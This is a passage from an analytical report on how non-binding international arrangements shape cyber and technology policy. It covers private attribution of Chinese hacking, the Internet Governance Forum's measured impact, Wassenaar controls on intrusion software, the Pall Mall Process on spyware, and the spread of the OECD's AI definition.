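When Obama and Xi announced their understanding, critics expected it to fail because nobody could prove who was behind a hack. Porter argues that they overlooked private security companies. Hacking groups reuse tools, servers and staff against many victims, so a company with customers around the world can recognise a group and track its activity over several years. FireEye's customers included more than half of the 500 largest American companies, and it had data from before the understanding for comparison. A US official told reporters that FireEye's report would factor into the government's own monitoring of China's compliance.

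Porter also argues that public evidence of a fall in total break-ins makes it easier for a government to keep its side of the deal, because a few ambiguous break-ins will follow any such agreement and political opponents can use them to claim that the other side is cheating. This evidence also provides the visibility that Downs and colleagues assume in their model of retaliation.

This argument is weakened by the fact that security companies can count break-ins much better than they can establish whether one violated the pledge. They often don't know what the hackers took, and they rarely see where it went. The Strategist's *Combating the cyber heists that are costing the global economy* points out that investigators may not know whether a hack was official. The United States says that one Chinese group, APT41, attacked video game companies for itself while also working for the state. FireEye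 was unsure how much direction each of the 72 groups it tracked received from Beijing. Private monitoring therefore works best for detecting a large and general change, such as the one after 2014. A government that stole less often and chose targets with some military use could break the pledge for years without a security company being able to prove it.

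## The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, has no power to negotiate government commitments like the UN cyber norms or the G20 pledge. Its supporters still credit it with changing how African networks connect, how regulators license small rural networks, and who oversees the internet's addresses and names.

### An open meeting and its offshoots

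Governments agreed to create the IGF at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, and it first met in Athens the next year. The UN Secretary-General convenes it, and officials, companies, engineers, academics and campaigners can all propose sessions and speak. They discuss policy, exchange good practice and advise on how to make internet access cheaper in developing countries. The 2025 meeting in Norway had more than 9,000 participants from over 165 countries, according to the IGF's *Report on the Implementation of the Outcomes of the World Summit* (2025). Between meetings, groups called dynamic coalitions work on single topics and publish guides or declarations without needing government approval.

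There are also 177 national, regional and youth forums, up from 43 in 2015. Local organisers start them without instructions from the UN and choose their own topics. To be recognised by the IGF's secretariat, a forum must hold open, non-commercial meetings and have at least three groups, such as government, business and civil society, on its organising team. Through these forums, ideas from the global meeting can reach the ministries and companies able to act on them, and local experience can reach the global meeting.

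The IGF's mandate was temporary at first. The UN's members renewed it in 2010 and 2015, then made the forum permanent in December 2025, at the end of a review marking 20 years since the Tunis summit. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) also calls for stable funding and for a dialogue among governments, open to the forum's other participants. States adopted the document by consensus, according to *WSIS+20 Review*, a summary from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

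### How researchers tried to measure its impact

*Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for the IGF's influence. The British government commissioned the study, which was meant to inform the UN's review. The researchers interviewed 48 people and used software to track topics across about 1,500 documents, mostly session proposals and transcripts. They count internet exchange points and community networks as direct impacts, meaning they found strong evidence that the forum influenced a particular policy outcome. They count the end of US oversight of internet addresses and names as an indirect impact, meaning the forum contributed alongside wider causes.

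The document analysis measures what people talked about, showing, for example, that sessions on disinformation multiplied in 2017, after the subject had become a political scandal. The study depends heavily on its interviewees for evidence that talk led to action, and they were not a neutral group. The researchers looked for people with long experience of the forum and gave priority to those who had held leading roles in it or in the internet industry. Two worked for the forum's secretariat. Most of the interviews took place at the 2023 meeting in Kyoto. The questionnaire asked for success stories and for one thing the IGF could do better, but not for cases where it had tried to change something and failed.

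Even so, only 70% of this sympathetic sample agreed that they could think of at least one useful policy impact on their region or group, which is a low standard for judging the forum.

### African internet exchange points

An internet exchange point is a place where networks connect to swap traffic locally. Without one, a message between customers of two providers in Nairobi may travel to another continent and back, and the providers pay for the international link. ICANN and the Internet Society's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* (2025) cites a 2012 study that found Kenya's exchange cut the delay on local traffic from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10 and saved providers almost $1.5 million a year.

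Caeiro and colleagues call the IGF a "key driver" of the growth of Internet exchange points in Africa. The table combines their figures with later or intermediate counts from *AXIS* (2016), published by AfPIF, an annual meeting of African network operators, and from Intelligent CIO Africa's *Why growth of Internet Exchange Points is so important for Africa*.

| Year | Exchange points in Africa | Source |
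|---|---|---|
| 2007 | "Barely 12" | Interviewee quoted by Caeiro and colleagues |
| 2010 | 19 | Caeiro and colleagues |
| 2016 | 36 | AfPIF |
| 2020 | 46 | Caeiro and colleagues |
| 2023 | 53 | Caeiro and colleagues |
| 2025 | 57 | Intelligent CIO Africa |

The figure for 2007 is the recollection of one person who works for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access and has long campaigned for exchanges.

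The date of the 19 exchanges matters more. If Africa had 19 in 2010, the number grew by two or three a year throughout the period, with no sudden acceleration to explain. But TechAfrica News (2021), reporting Internet Society figures, dates the same 19 to 2012. In that case, the number grew by about four a year from 2012 to 2016, when a large donor project was under way, and by between one and two a year before that.

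Mauritius is an example of the steps between a conference session and a working exchange. The IGF's 2007 meeting in Rio de Janeiro included a session on exchange points in less developed markets, and further panels followed. The African Union's African Internet Exchange System (AXIS) project started in May 2011, according to *African Internet eXchange System (AXIS)*, a project summary from Luxembourg's development agency, LuxDev. The summary lists €5.1 million from an EU fund for African infrastructure and €300,000 from Luxembourg.

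The Internet Society ran the training. Wanjiku writes on AfPIF's website that, in countries without an exchange, the Society first brought local interests together to discuss creating one and then taught engineers the technical side. AU-PIDA's *Mauritius IXP*, a project page from the African Union's infrastructure programme, adds that AXIS could supply equipment where necessary. By September 2015, oAfrica, a website that logs African exchanges, had added Mauritius to its list, along with five other countries that had received AXIS training. PC Tech Magazine's *African Union launches Internet Exchange Point in Mauritius* quotes a senior Mauritian official thanking the African Union Commission for its support.

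We lack evidence that the session in Rio led to AXIS, or that anyone in Mauritius acted because of the IGF. Caeiro and colleagues say that Africa's regional forums began discussing how to pay for more exchanges in 2012, and that money from Luxembourg and the EU fund followed. But AXIS had begun the year before, so those discussions cannot have prompted it. Earlier sessions at the global meeting might have, but Caeiro and colleagues cite no donor or African Union official who says they did.

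AXIS has a stronger claim, since it paid for training and twelve of the countries it supported later set up exchanges. But about 30 countries took part, so training alone was not enough. Its supporters exaggerate too. AfPIF quotes one as saying that AXIS and AfPIF's own meetings had led to exchanges in "virtually every African country" that lacked one, but then reports that only half of African countries had any.

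Network operators also had commercial reasons to build exchanges. They could save on international links, and an estimate given at a 2017 regional forum in the Pacific put the cost of a basic exchange at only $1,000. Falling equipment costs would have helped, although cheaper international capacity also reduces the savings from keeping traffic local. Large content companies now make exchanges more valuable by connecting to them. Meta connects to 27 exchanges in ten African countries, according to tech.africa's *Inside Meta's African network*.

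The IGF's most plausible contribution was at the national level. Rival providers have to trust one another before they will share an internet exchange, and regulators may have to clarify whether it needs a licence. Caeiro and colleagues describe national forums as neutral places where providers and regulators could settle these questions. According to one session at the IGF's 2018 meeting, discussions at Bosnia's national forum had led to an exchange there. A fair test would compare how soon exchanges opened in similar countries with and without an active national forum, but the study doesn't do this. Until someone does, "key driver" is too strong a description of the forum's role.

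The exchanges do at least carry traffic for much of the continent. According to Internet Society Pulse's *South Africa*, an average of 68% of networks in Africa either belong to an exchange or buy service from a member.

### Licences for community networks

Community networks are small networks that local people own and run, usually in places where commercial providers see no profit. Argentina, Bolivia, Kenya and Mexico have introduced licences for them, and Kenya has committed money to support about 100. Caeiro and colleagues trace much of this to an IGF dynamic coalition that grew out of discussions in 2015.

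The best evidence comes from Brazil. When its telecoms regulator recognised community networks in 2020, its announcement cited the coalition's manual on building them. The citation shows that an IGF document reached the officials responsible, though it does not prove that the manual prompted their decision.

Elsewhere the timing is less clear. An Internet Society study found that seven Latin American countries already had some kind of favourable rule by 2018, and regulators may have begun work on several of them before the coalition existed. The coalition also had help from Canadian and Swedish aid agencies, which funded early work in 2016, and from campaign groups such as the Association for Progressive Communications, which led that work. The interviewee who credits the coalition most strongly comes from that association. ICANN and the Internet Society also report that the Internet Society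 gave more than $3.1 million to 85 community networks between 2020 and 2024. The IGF gave these campaigners access to regulators and an official-looking platform, which may have sped up reforms they would have sought anyway.

### The end of US oversight of addresses and names

ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the master lists of internet addresses and of top-level domains such as .org. The US government long oversaw this work, an arrangement other governments had attacked at the Tunis summit. In March 2014 the United States announced that it would give up this role once the internet community had agreed on a plan, and its oversight ended on 30 September 2016.

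Caeiro and colleagues argue that the IGF helped people accept the transfer. At a formal conference on telecoms regulations in 2012, the United States and 55 other countries walked out or refused to sign the result. But at the IGF, the people drafting the transfer plan could test ideas in sessions and private conversations without committing anyone to a position. The forum rearranged its 2014 programme to make room for the subject and returned to it in 2015. One interviewee thought the transfer would not have happened without the IGF, but called the forum only one of the reasons.

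Those meetings took place after the American decision, so they could have affected the plan and its reception but not the decision itself. The US government had said in the late 1990s that it intended to hand over the role, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in 2013 had made its position harder to defend. Earlier IGF debates, which began in 2007, may have added to the pressure. The contrast with 2012 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because governments were then arguing over a binding treaty, whereas by 2014 the one government with the power to block the change supported it.

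Caeiro and colleagues also note that the subject disappeared from the IGF's annual reports after the transfer, which they read as a sign of universal acceptance. But participants who disliked the result would also have had little reason to keep debating it once it was final. Their label of indirect impact fits this case well, because the forum probably made agreement easier, though nobody can say by how much.

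### Internet shutdowns

Governments kept shutting down the internet despite repeated criticism in UN forums. The UN Human Rights Council condemned the intentional disruption of access to information online in 2016. Shutdowns were among the ten most discussed subjects at the IGF's 2022 meeting in Ethiopia. The resolution that made the IGF permanent also stresses the importance of refraining from shutdowns.

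The main count comes from the digital rights group Access Now and a coalition of partners. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports the latest totals.

| Year | Shutdowns recorded |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 289 |
| 2024 | 304 |
| 2025 | 313 |

Internet shutdowns affected 52 countries in 2025, up from 28 in 2016, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025* (2026). Tanzania hosted the African regional forum in 2025 and had eight shutdowns that year. Uganda's ministry used its national forum to consult on cyber laws in 2009 and 2010, but the government cut internet access during the elections in early 2026. Iran imposed one of its longest national blackouts at about the same time, weeks after the General Assembly adopted its resolution by consensus.

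These totals are minimums. They include blocks on single platforms and 18 shutdowns in 2025 that came from outside the affected country. The coalition has grown from about 70 organisations in 2016 to more than 366, so part of the long-term rise probably reflects better detection. There might have been even more shutdowns without the criticism. Still, the figures show no sign that governments have abandoned the practice.

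Incentives explain much of the difference between exchange points and shutdowns. An exchange saves money for the companies that build it, so a forum only has to help them cooperate. A government facing protests or a close election may want a shutdown despite the norm against them, and the forum can neither punish it nor offer it anything in return for restraint. Armed conflict, the most common setting for shutdowns, accounted for 125 of them in 2025. Some of the firmer resistance has come from courts. In 2025, West Africa's regional court ruled that a shutdown in Senegal was unlawful.

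### Is it only a "talking shop"?

Critics have long called the IGF a talking shop, and many participants share part of the complaint. Speakers at a session of the 2024 meeting wanted more tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *Main Session 4* (2024). *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026), which is based on a discussion among people close to the forum, warns that permanent status could entrench its weaknesses. David Souter, who opened the discussion, asked how much the IGF affects thinking in major governments, the World Bank or the boardrooms of large technology companies. Another speaker said that the dynamic coalitions and similar groups produce work that few people know about and that rarely influences policy.

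Defenders reply that the forum is useful because it doesn't negotiate texts. Officials can speak candidly when nobody will hold them to a draft, and they can hear objections to a planned law before their government commits to it. Participants then act through ministries, companies or technical bodies. ICANN and the Internet Society concede that this makes the IGF's impact "difficult to trace". Both organisations have an interest in defending the forum, and the Internet Society's *Internet Governance Forum (IGF)* says the society helps to fund it.

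The reply is reasonable, but only up to a point. A regulator who learns how to license an internet exchange from an informal conversation has no resolution to cite, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence against the IGF than against the UN cyber norms. But this doesn't show that the IGF's influence was large, since the same argument could be made for a forum that had none.

Jordan Carter, of the body that runs Australia's .au domain, proposed an experiment that would make the question easier to answer. The IGF would hold a session on one concrete choice, such as age limits for social media, set out the options and their drawbacks, and link the results to later policy decisions. Governments would not have to negotiate or endorse anything, but researchers would have a dated document to look for in ministries' files.

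## The Wassenaar Arrangement, the Pall Mall Process and the trade in hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement's influence is easier to trace in government records than the Internet Governance Forum's, because its 42 member states copy its lists of weapons and sensitive technology into their own export laws. In 2013 they added tools for breaking into computers and phones to the lists. The new entry bound companies throughout the EU within thirteen months, although no treaty required it. The United States took more than eight years to implement it, largely because the wording also covered tools that defenders use. Britain and France have since started a forum on the trade in these tools, the Pall Mall Process, which has no control lists and has produced much less visible change.

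### How a voluntary list becomes law

The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, through which Western governments had kept technology from the Soviet bloc. By its own account, its members maintain one list for munitions and another for dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. They agree changes by consensus, usually at a plenary each December, and keep their deliberations confidential. Each government then applies the lists through national law and decides alone whether to license a sale. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) points out that, unlike COCOM's members, Wassenaar's cannot review or veto one another's sales beforehand.

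The WTO describes the group's decisions as "politically binding", so a government that ignores a list breaks a promise but no law. But once a country adds an item to its export law, a company that sells it abroad without a required licence commits an offence. How soon the item is added depends on the country's legislation.

| Jurisdiction | How list changes enter the law | When the 2013 entry took effect |
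|---|---|---|
| Israel (not a member) | Export law refers to the current Wassenaar list | Immediately |
| European Union | The European Commission updates a common EU list | 31 December 2014 |
| United States | The Commerce Department writes a new rule | 7 March 2022 |

Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that Israel's law refers to the list "as periodically updated", so Israel needed no new legislation. In the EU, a law of April 2014 gave the European Commission a new power to update the EU list itself (European Commission, 2015). The Commission first used this power in October 2014, in an update that also included changes export control groups had agreed as early as 2011. Some items had waited about three years, probably because the EU had no quick way to add them until then.

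The documents show a close link between the EU's action and the forum. In a statement accompanying the April 2014 law, reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU institutions took note of the Wassenaar agreement of 4 December 2013. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1382/2014* (2014) relied on a power to align the list with commitments that member states had accepted in such groups. Britain and France, which had proposed the 2013 additions, could have controlled these products without the forum. The forum mainly affected the other countries, many of which would otherwise probably have acted later, with different wording, or not at all.

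### What the 2013 entry covered

Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* gives the agreed text. France's proposal dealt with systems that monitor traffic across a national network. Britain's introduced the term "intrusion software", meaning software that meets two conditions:

- someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections; and
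- it extracts or changes data, or alters the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The entry controlled the systems that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself. If a police force abroad buys spyware, for example, the seller needs a licence to export the console that officers use to run it, but the owner of an infected phone can carry it across a border without one.

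But defenders use similar tools. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks before criminals do, and the testers' software has to get past the same protections. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to convince the manufacturer that the flaw is real. Explaining the exploit to a manufacturer abroad could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Privacy International, which had campaigned for the controls, warned within days that the definition was too broad.

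Ruohonen and Kimppa argue that the definition could even cover firewalls and antivirus programs, because these extract data. That seems exaggerated, since an ordinary firewall is not designed to evade detection or defeat protections. Their criticism is much stronger for penetration-testing tools and exploits.

### The American draft and the researchers' objections

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and it expressly covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Officials would normally have refused a licence for products with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about, and they could have asked applicants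 for source code.

The department received almost 300 comments. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which contains the later rule and an official history of the dispute, groups the objections into three: the entries covered more than governments had intended, legitimate security work would need too many licences, and the control on development technology could cripple research. Google and several security companies, including FireEye, opposed the draft. They had money at stake, but even Privacy International, which supported the controls, conceded in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research.

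Some evidence of harm also came from outside the United States. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because of uncertainty over export rules based on the new entry. Such contests pay researchers for exploits and pass the details to manufacturers, who can then fix the flaws. The withdrawal shows that uncertainty about the rules can lead a company to give up defensive work even when no official has refused a licence, though a single case doesn't show how much research was harmed overall.

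The United States dropped the draft and went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, it wanted to remove the concept of intrusion software altogether. It did not get that, but in December 2017 the members published three changes:

- The entry now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, which described malicious tools more precisely.
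- A note exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.
- Another note exempted products that only provide basic software updates.

Ruohonen and Kimppa thought that the exemption for disclosure still left room for interpretation. Even so, it addressed the researchers' most serious complaint.

The American rule followed in October 2021. Its licence exception lets companies export these items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries or most sales to governments on several lists of countries of concern. A company also can't use the exception if it has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without their owners' permission. Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) reports that the department delayed the rule's start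 from January to March 2022.

The United States adopted an entry it had tried to delete, which is good evidence that the forum influenced its rules. By 2021 it also had another reason to act, because journalists had just exposed widespread abuse of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The Commerce Department's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), emphasized that danger in its title. Concern about spyware may explain the timing, but the rule's definition of intrusion software came from Wassenaar. The rule probably had little effect on companies, since the department expected the impact to be "minimal".

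The American procedure was slow, but public consultation exposed the bad wording before it became law. Under the EU's faster procedure, the same wording took effect and stayed in force until Wassenaar's members corrected it.

### What changed for companies

Privacy International's *EU catches up, takes steps to control export of intrusion spyware* named three companies that would now have to apply for export licences: FinFisher, Hacking Team and Amesys. Italy's treatment of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies, shows how much the controls depended on the officials who applied them. In autumn 2014, before the EU controls took effect, the Italian government used an existing emergency power to require licences for the company's exports, citing the risk of repression. It relaxed the requirement after the company lobbied against it. In 2015,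 after the EU controls had taken effect, Italy gave Hacking Team a broad licence covering many countries. That July, hackers published the company's emails, which revealed sales to governments including Sudan's. Italy revoked the broad licence in spring 2016, and the company then needed separate approval for sales outside the EU.

The EU entry did not change between Italy granting the licence and revoking it, so the leak is a better explanation for the revocation. A dispute with Egypt, one of the company's customers, over the murder of an Italian student may have contributed. The entry still mattered because it meant officials already had the power to refuse sales when they decided to use it. Germany used its export law more forcefully. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of FinFisher, which had already gone out of business, with selling spyware to Turkey without a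 licence.

Published licence data give a broader but less detailed picture. A report from the Council of the EU counts 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024. Governments approved 293 and refused 13, or about 4% of those decisions. The number of licences was fairly stable from 2023, while refusals appeared to be falling. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, 233 of the applications were for systems that intercept telecommunications, 46 for monitoring software and only 18 for intrusion software.

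A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the controls are weak, because companies may not apply for sales they expect officials to block. The small number of applications for intrusion software also doesn't prove that the controls deterred exports, because some companies may sell mainly within the EU, where they generally don't need an export licence, or from an office outside it. A researcher would need to know which customers the companies turned away, which the totals don't include.

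If controls in member states were pushing sellers out, more of them should have moved to countries outside the arrangement, but there is little evidence that they have. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) traced connections between 435 entities in 42 countries, so sellers have many places to choose from. Yet Intellexa, which sold the Predator spyware, made one of the best-known moves in the opposite direction. It shifted operations from Cyprus, the only EU country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, to Greece, a member, after Cypriot police investigated its founder's surveillance van in 2019. EU export law applied in both countries, and the Greek government later admitted that it had licensed a sale of Predator to Madagascar. A seller looking for easier rules may therefore need only a country whose ministry grants licences more readily, even if its control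 list is the same.

Israel, which is not a member of the arrangement, also controlled the listed items by law, but its defence ministry approved exports of Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists and opponents. Adding an item to the Wassenaar list can therefore bind companies quickly where a country already has an export law, a procedure for updating it and a licensing office, but it restrains sales only if licensing officials are willing to refuse them. New entries also require consensus, so Russia, which is still a member, can block them.

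### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a category that includes spyware, software vulnerabilities for sale and hackers for hire. While export lists cover sellers, the Process also addresses governments as buyers and users. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have acquired such capabilities.

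*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) is the process's main text. Governments adopted it in Paris in April 2025. Supporters of the code should consider the risk of repression when they license exports, check the companies they buy from, identify ways to penalise abusers, and help victims. Much of the wording is weak. Under 16 of the 47 practices, governments need only "explore" opportunities, such as excluding irresponsible companies from public contracts, so a ministry could comply by discussing a measure without adopting it.

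The French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025) says that 45 states and international organisations attended the Paris conference. Twenty-five states had backed the code by late April, and Latvia and Belgium had brought the total to 27 by October. The supporters include several states that Finnemore and Sikkink would call critical, such as the United States, which has a major influence on the market, and Italy, which hosts spyware companies. Poland, Hungary and Greece, where governments faced spyware scandals, also signed. Israel and India, where important sellers are based, did not sign, and neither did Spain, whose absence Alexandra Paulus of the German institute SWP called "striking".

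In November 2026 the process added guidelines for companies. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that the governments of 14 of the 43 countries represented at the meeting endorsed them. The guidelines ask companies to vet customers, build in safeguards and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. The guidelines carry no penalties, and the companies most in need of restraint had little part in the process. The Record reported in 2025 that industry participants such as NCC Group and Thales did not sell the kind of intrusion services behind the abuses. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, quotes an Access Now lawyer as saying that campaigners asked for mandatory technical "kill switches" but did not get them.

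The best evidence of influence so far concerns discussions inside governments. Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that drafting the code set off debates about these tools that governments had not held before. Britain and France also run quarterly workshops for the supporters. But neither Panagiotopoulos nor Starks identifies a refused export licence, a cancelled purchase or a sanction that resulted from the code. Some may have gone unrecorded, since the process has no reporting system. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that countries were taking national measures but that there was no "clear and coherent way to track that". The EU licence data for 2024 predate the code, so they cannot show its effect.

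The code requires little of the governments that sign it. In August 2025, four months after the United States signed, its immigration enforcement agency revived a contract with Paragon, an Israeli-founded spyware company. Researchers had already found Paragon's Graphite spyware on the phones of journalists in Europe. The code did not clearly forbid the contract, since it allows lawful use of such tools and lets each government judge its own suppliers.

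Abuse has also continued in countries outside the process. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement. Neither Serbia nor Israel supports the code, so the case is better evidence about the code's reach than about whether its supporters keep their promises. According to Paganini's *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (2026), victims in Europe still face years of legal battles as governments invoke national security.

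The legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin argues that the code normalises spyware by setting terms for its "responsible" use. The code's defenders could reply that a ban would attract few of the governments that already own these tools. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar 2026) calls for a binding and enforceable framework instead of the code. Paulus doubts that governments which regard spyware as important to their security would voluntarily accept any mechanism to hold them to account. A treaty with such a mechanism would face the same resistance.

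### Sanctions and lawsuits against spyware companies

Most of the visible pressure on spyware companies came from outside the Pall Mall Process, and much of it came before the process began. The United States restricted American exports to NSO Group in November 2021. Israeli newspapers reported later that month that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened American security or that foreign governments had misused. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for hacking its users, and in 2025 it won damages and a court order barring NSO from targeting its service.

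The United States also imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa and its founder in March 2024, a month after the London meeting. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the US government had already restricted trade with Intellexa in 2023 and the code was still a year away. The code later recommended financial and travel restrictions, which the United States was already using, so Pawlak and Rupp would call this alignment.

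These measures also had legal force, which the Pall Mall Process lacks. A company on an American trade blacklist can lose suppliers and investors even if its own government does not care about the code. To credit the process with a similar effect, researchers would need to find another supporter that adopted sanctions or excluded a supplier after April 2025 and cited the code as its reason. Martin reports that pressure on companies to follow the new guidelines is expected to come from governments that buy the tools and license their export. If governments write the guidelines into their contracts and licence conditions, the Pall Mall Process would gain the same kind of legal backing that Wassenaar's lists already have.

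## The OECD AI Principles and the G7 code for AI developers

Like Wassenaar's control lists, some OECD recommendations have become part of national law, although countries have no standing procedure for copying them. Legislators in Europe and the United States have adopted the OECD's definition of an "AI system" almost word for word. The OECD also collects reports from companies on how they follow a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 issued in 2023. Companies that changed their practice because of the code are much harder to find than laws influenced by the definition.

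### The privacy guidelines of 1980

In September 1980 the OECD recommended eight principles for handling personal data. Organisations should, for example, say why they are collecting data and let people see the data held about them. The preamble to Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites the OECD's request that members take the principles into account in their legislation, and the long title of New Zealand's Privacy Act of 1993 described the act as being in general accordance with them. Canada's privacy law of 2000 for companies draws on the principles indirectly, because it contains a Canadian Standards Association code whose drafters had worked from the OECD text.

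A preamble is weak evidence by itself, but Michael Kirby, an Australian judge, chaired both the OECD's expert group and the Australian Law Reform Commission, which published a draft privacy law in 1983. The commission had been studying privacy since 1976, so Australia might well have passed a privacy law anyway. The OECD probably influenced the law's content more than the decision to pass one.

The guidelines offered less that was new to the countries that had acted first. Sweden, the United States, West Germany and France all passed data protection laws between 1973 and 1978, and the OECD's experts drew on that experience. Pawlak and Rupp would class this as alignment. Countries that legislated later often also had a commercial reason, because a 1995 EU directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The precedent is encouraging for the OECD, but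 change was slow. Australia took eight years to pass its law, which at first covered mainly federal agencies and left out most companies.

### From the OECD to the G20

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Five of them set out values for anyone who develops or uses AI: benefits for people and the planet, respect for human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. The other five advise governments on matters such as research funding and training. All 36 OECD members and six other countries supported the principles.

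A month later the G20, under Japan's presidency, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. This brought in China and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not to the OECD. Neither had to change anything to endorse the principles, because they are broad and the G20 set up no review of what members did.

The OECD revised the principles in May 2024. The new text refers to misinformation and environmental sustainability, and says that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that threatens to cause undue harm. OECD members had already replaced the definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly because the old one did not clearly cover systems that generate text and images.

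### How the definition spread

Because the definition has two versions, readers can tell which one a legislator used. The US National AI Initiative Act became law in January 2021, while the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both date from 2024.

| Text | Objectives | What the system does | Environments it influences | Adaptiveness after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "real or virtual" | Not mentioned |
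| US law, 2021 | "human-defined" | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "real or virtual" | Not mentioned |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Infers from input how to generate outputs, including content | "physical or virtual" | Systems vary in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Infers from input how to generate outputs, including content | "physical or virtual" | Systems may exhibit it |
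| Council of Europe, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Infers from input how to generate outputs, including content | "physical or virtual" | Systems vary in it |

Legislators working independently are very unlikely to have all written about "virtual environments" or switched from "real" to "physical" at the same point. The American law follows the 2019 version and repeats part of the OECD's longer explanation of how AI systems work. The Council of Europe's wording matches the 2023 version almost exactly, and according to its explanatory report, the drafters took it from the OECD.

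In the EU's case, the influence may have gone both ways. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already used the OECD phrase "human-defined objectives", but it also listed "content" among a system's outputs, which the OECD did not do until 2023. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", five months before OECD members approved those words. The Parliament may have known of drafts under discussion at the OECD, or the OECD may have adjusted its text to match the Parliament's. Most EU governments are members of the OECD, so the same officials could have worked on both texts. The final act says that its definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations, which confirms that the negotiators wanted the definitions to match but does not show which body influenced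 the other.

This is still some of the best evidence that a non-binding forum influenced legislation. Without the OECD, the definitions in these laws would probably have differed more.

### Counts of national AI policies

The OECD reviewed implementation of the principles in 2021 and 2023. The reviews describe national AI strategies and give examples of policies that fit each principle. They draw on a public database to which governments submit their own policies. By 2023 it held more than 900 initiatives from about 70 jurisdictions.

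These numbers show that governments were active on AI, but not that the OECD's principles caused the activity. Canada and China both published national AI strategies in 2017, and France and Germany followed in 2018, all before the principles existed. China, which was not a party to the principles, would have appeared in any count of active governments. The database also sorts policies by the principle they fit, regardless of why governments adopted them. Pawlak and Rupp had the same difficulty when they counted EU measures that matched the UN cyber norms.

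Investment, competition between countries and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also gave governments reasons to act. The OECD intended its reviews to help officials learn from one another's examples. The reviews do not compare governments that endorsed the principles with similar ones that did not, so they cannot separate the principles' influence from these other causes.

### Whether the definition changed what developers do

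A definition can affect companies without imposing any duties itself, because it determines which systems a law covers. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly through a list of techniques that included ordinary statistical methods. The final EU act dropped the list and counts a system as AI only if it "infers" how to generate its outputs. As a result, some companies that sell simple statistical software probably avoided duties they would otherwise have had.

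The wording of the definition made little difference to the developers of the largest models, because any plausible definition would have covered ChatGPT. The EU's main duties for these companies also depend on a separate term, "general-purpose AI model", which the EU defined itself. The American law of 2021 organises federal research and places no safety duties on developers, and the Council of Europe's convention addresses governments. A shared definition may save international companies some legal work, but there is no sign that any developer tested a model differently or delayed a release because of it.

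### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7's code is addressed directly to developers. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023 and issued the code on 30 October. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from an American advocacy group, lists the code's 11 actions. Under the code, developers should, among other things, identify and reduce risks, watch for weaknesses after release, report publicly on their systems, protect them against theft and help people recognise AI-generated content.

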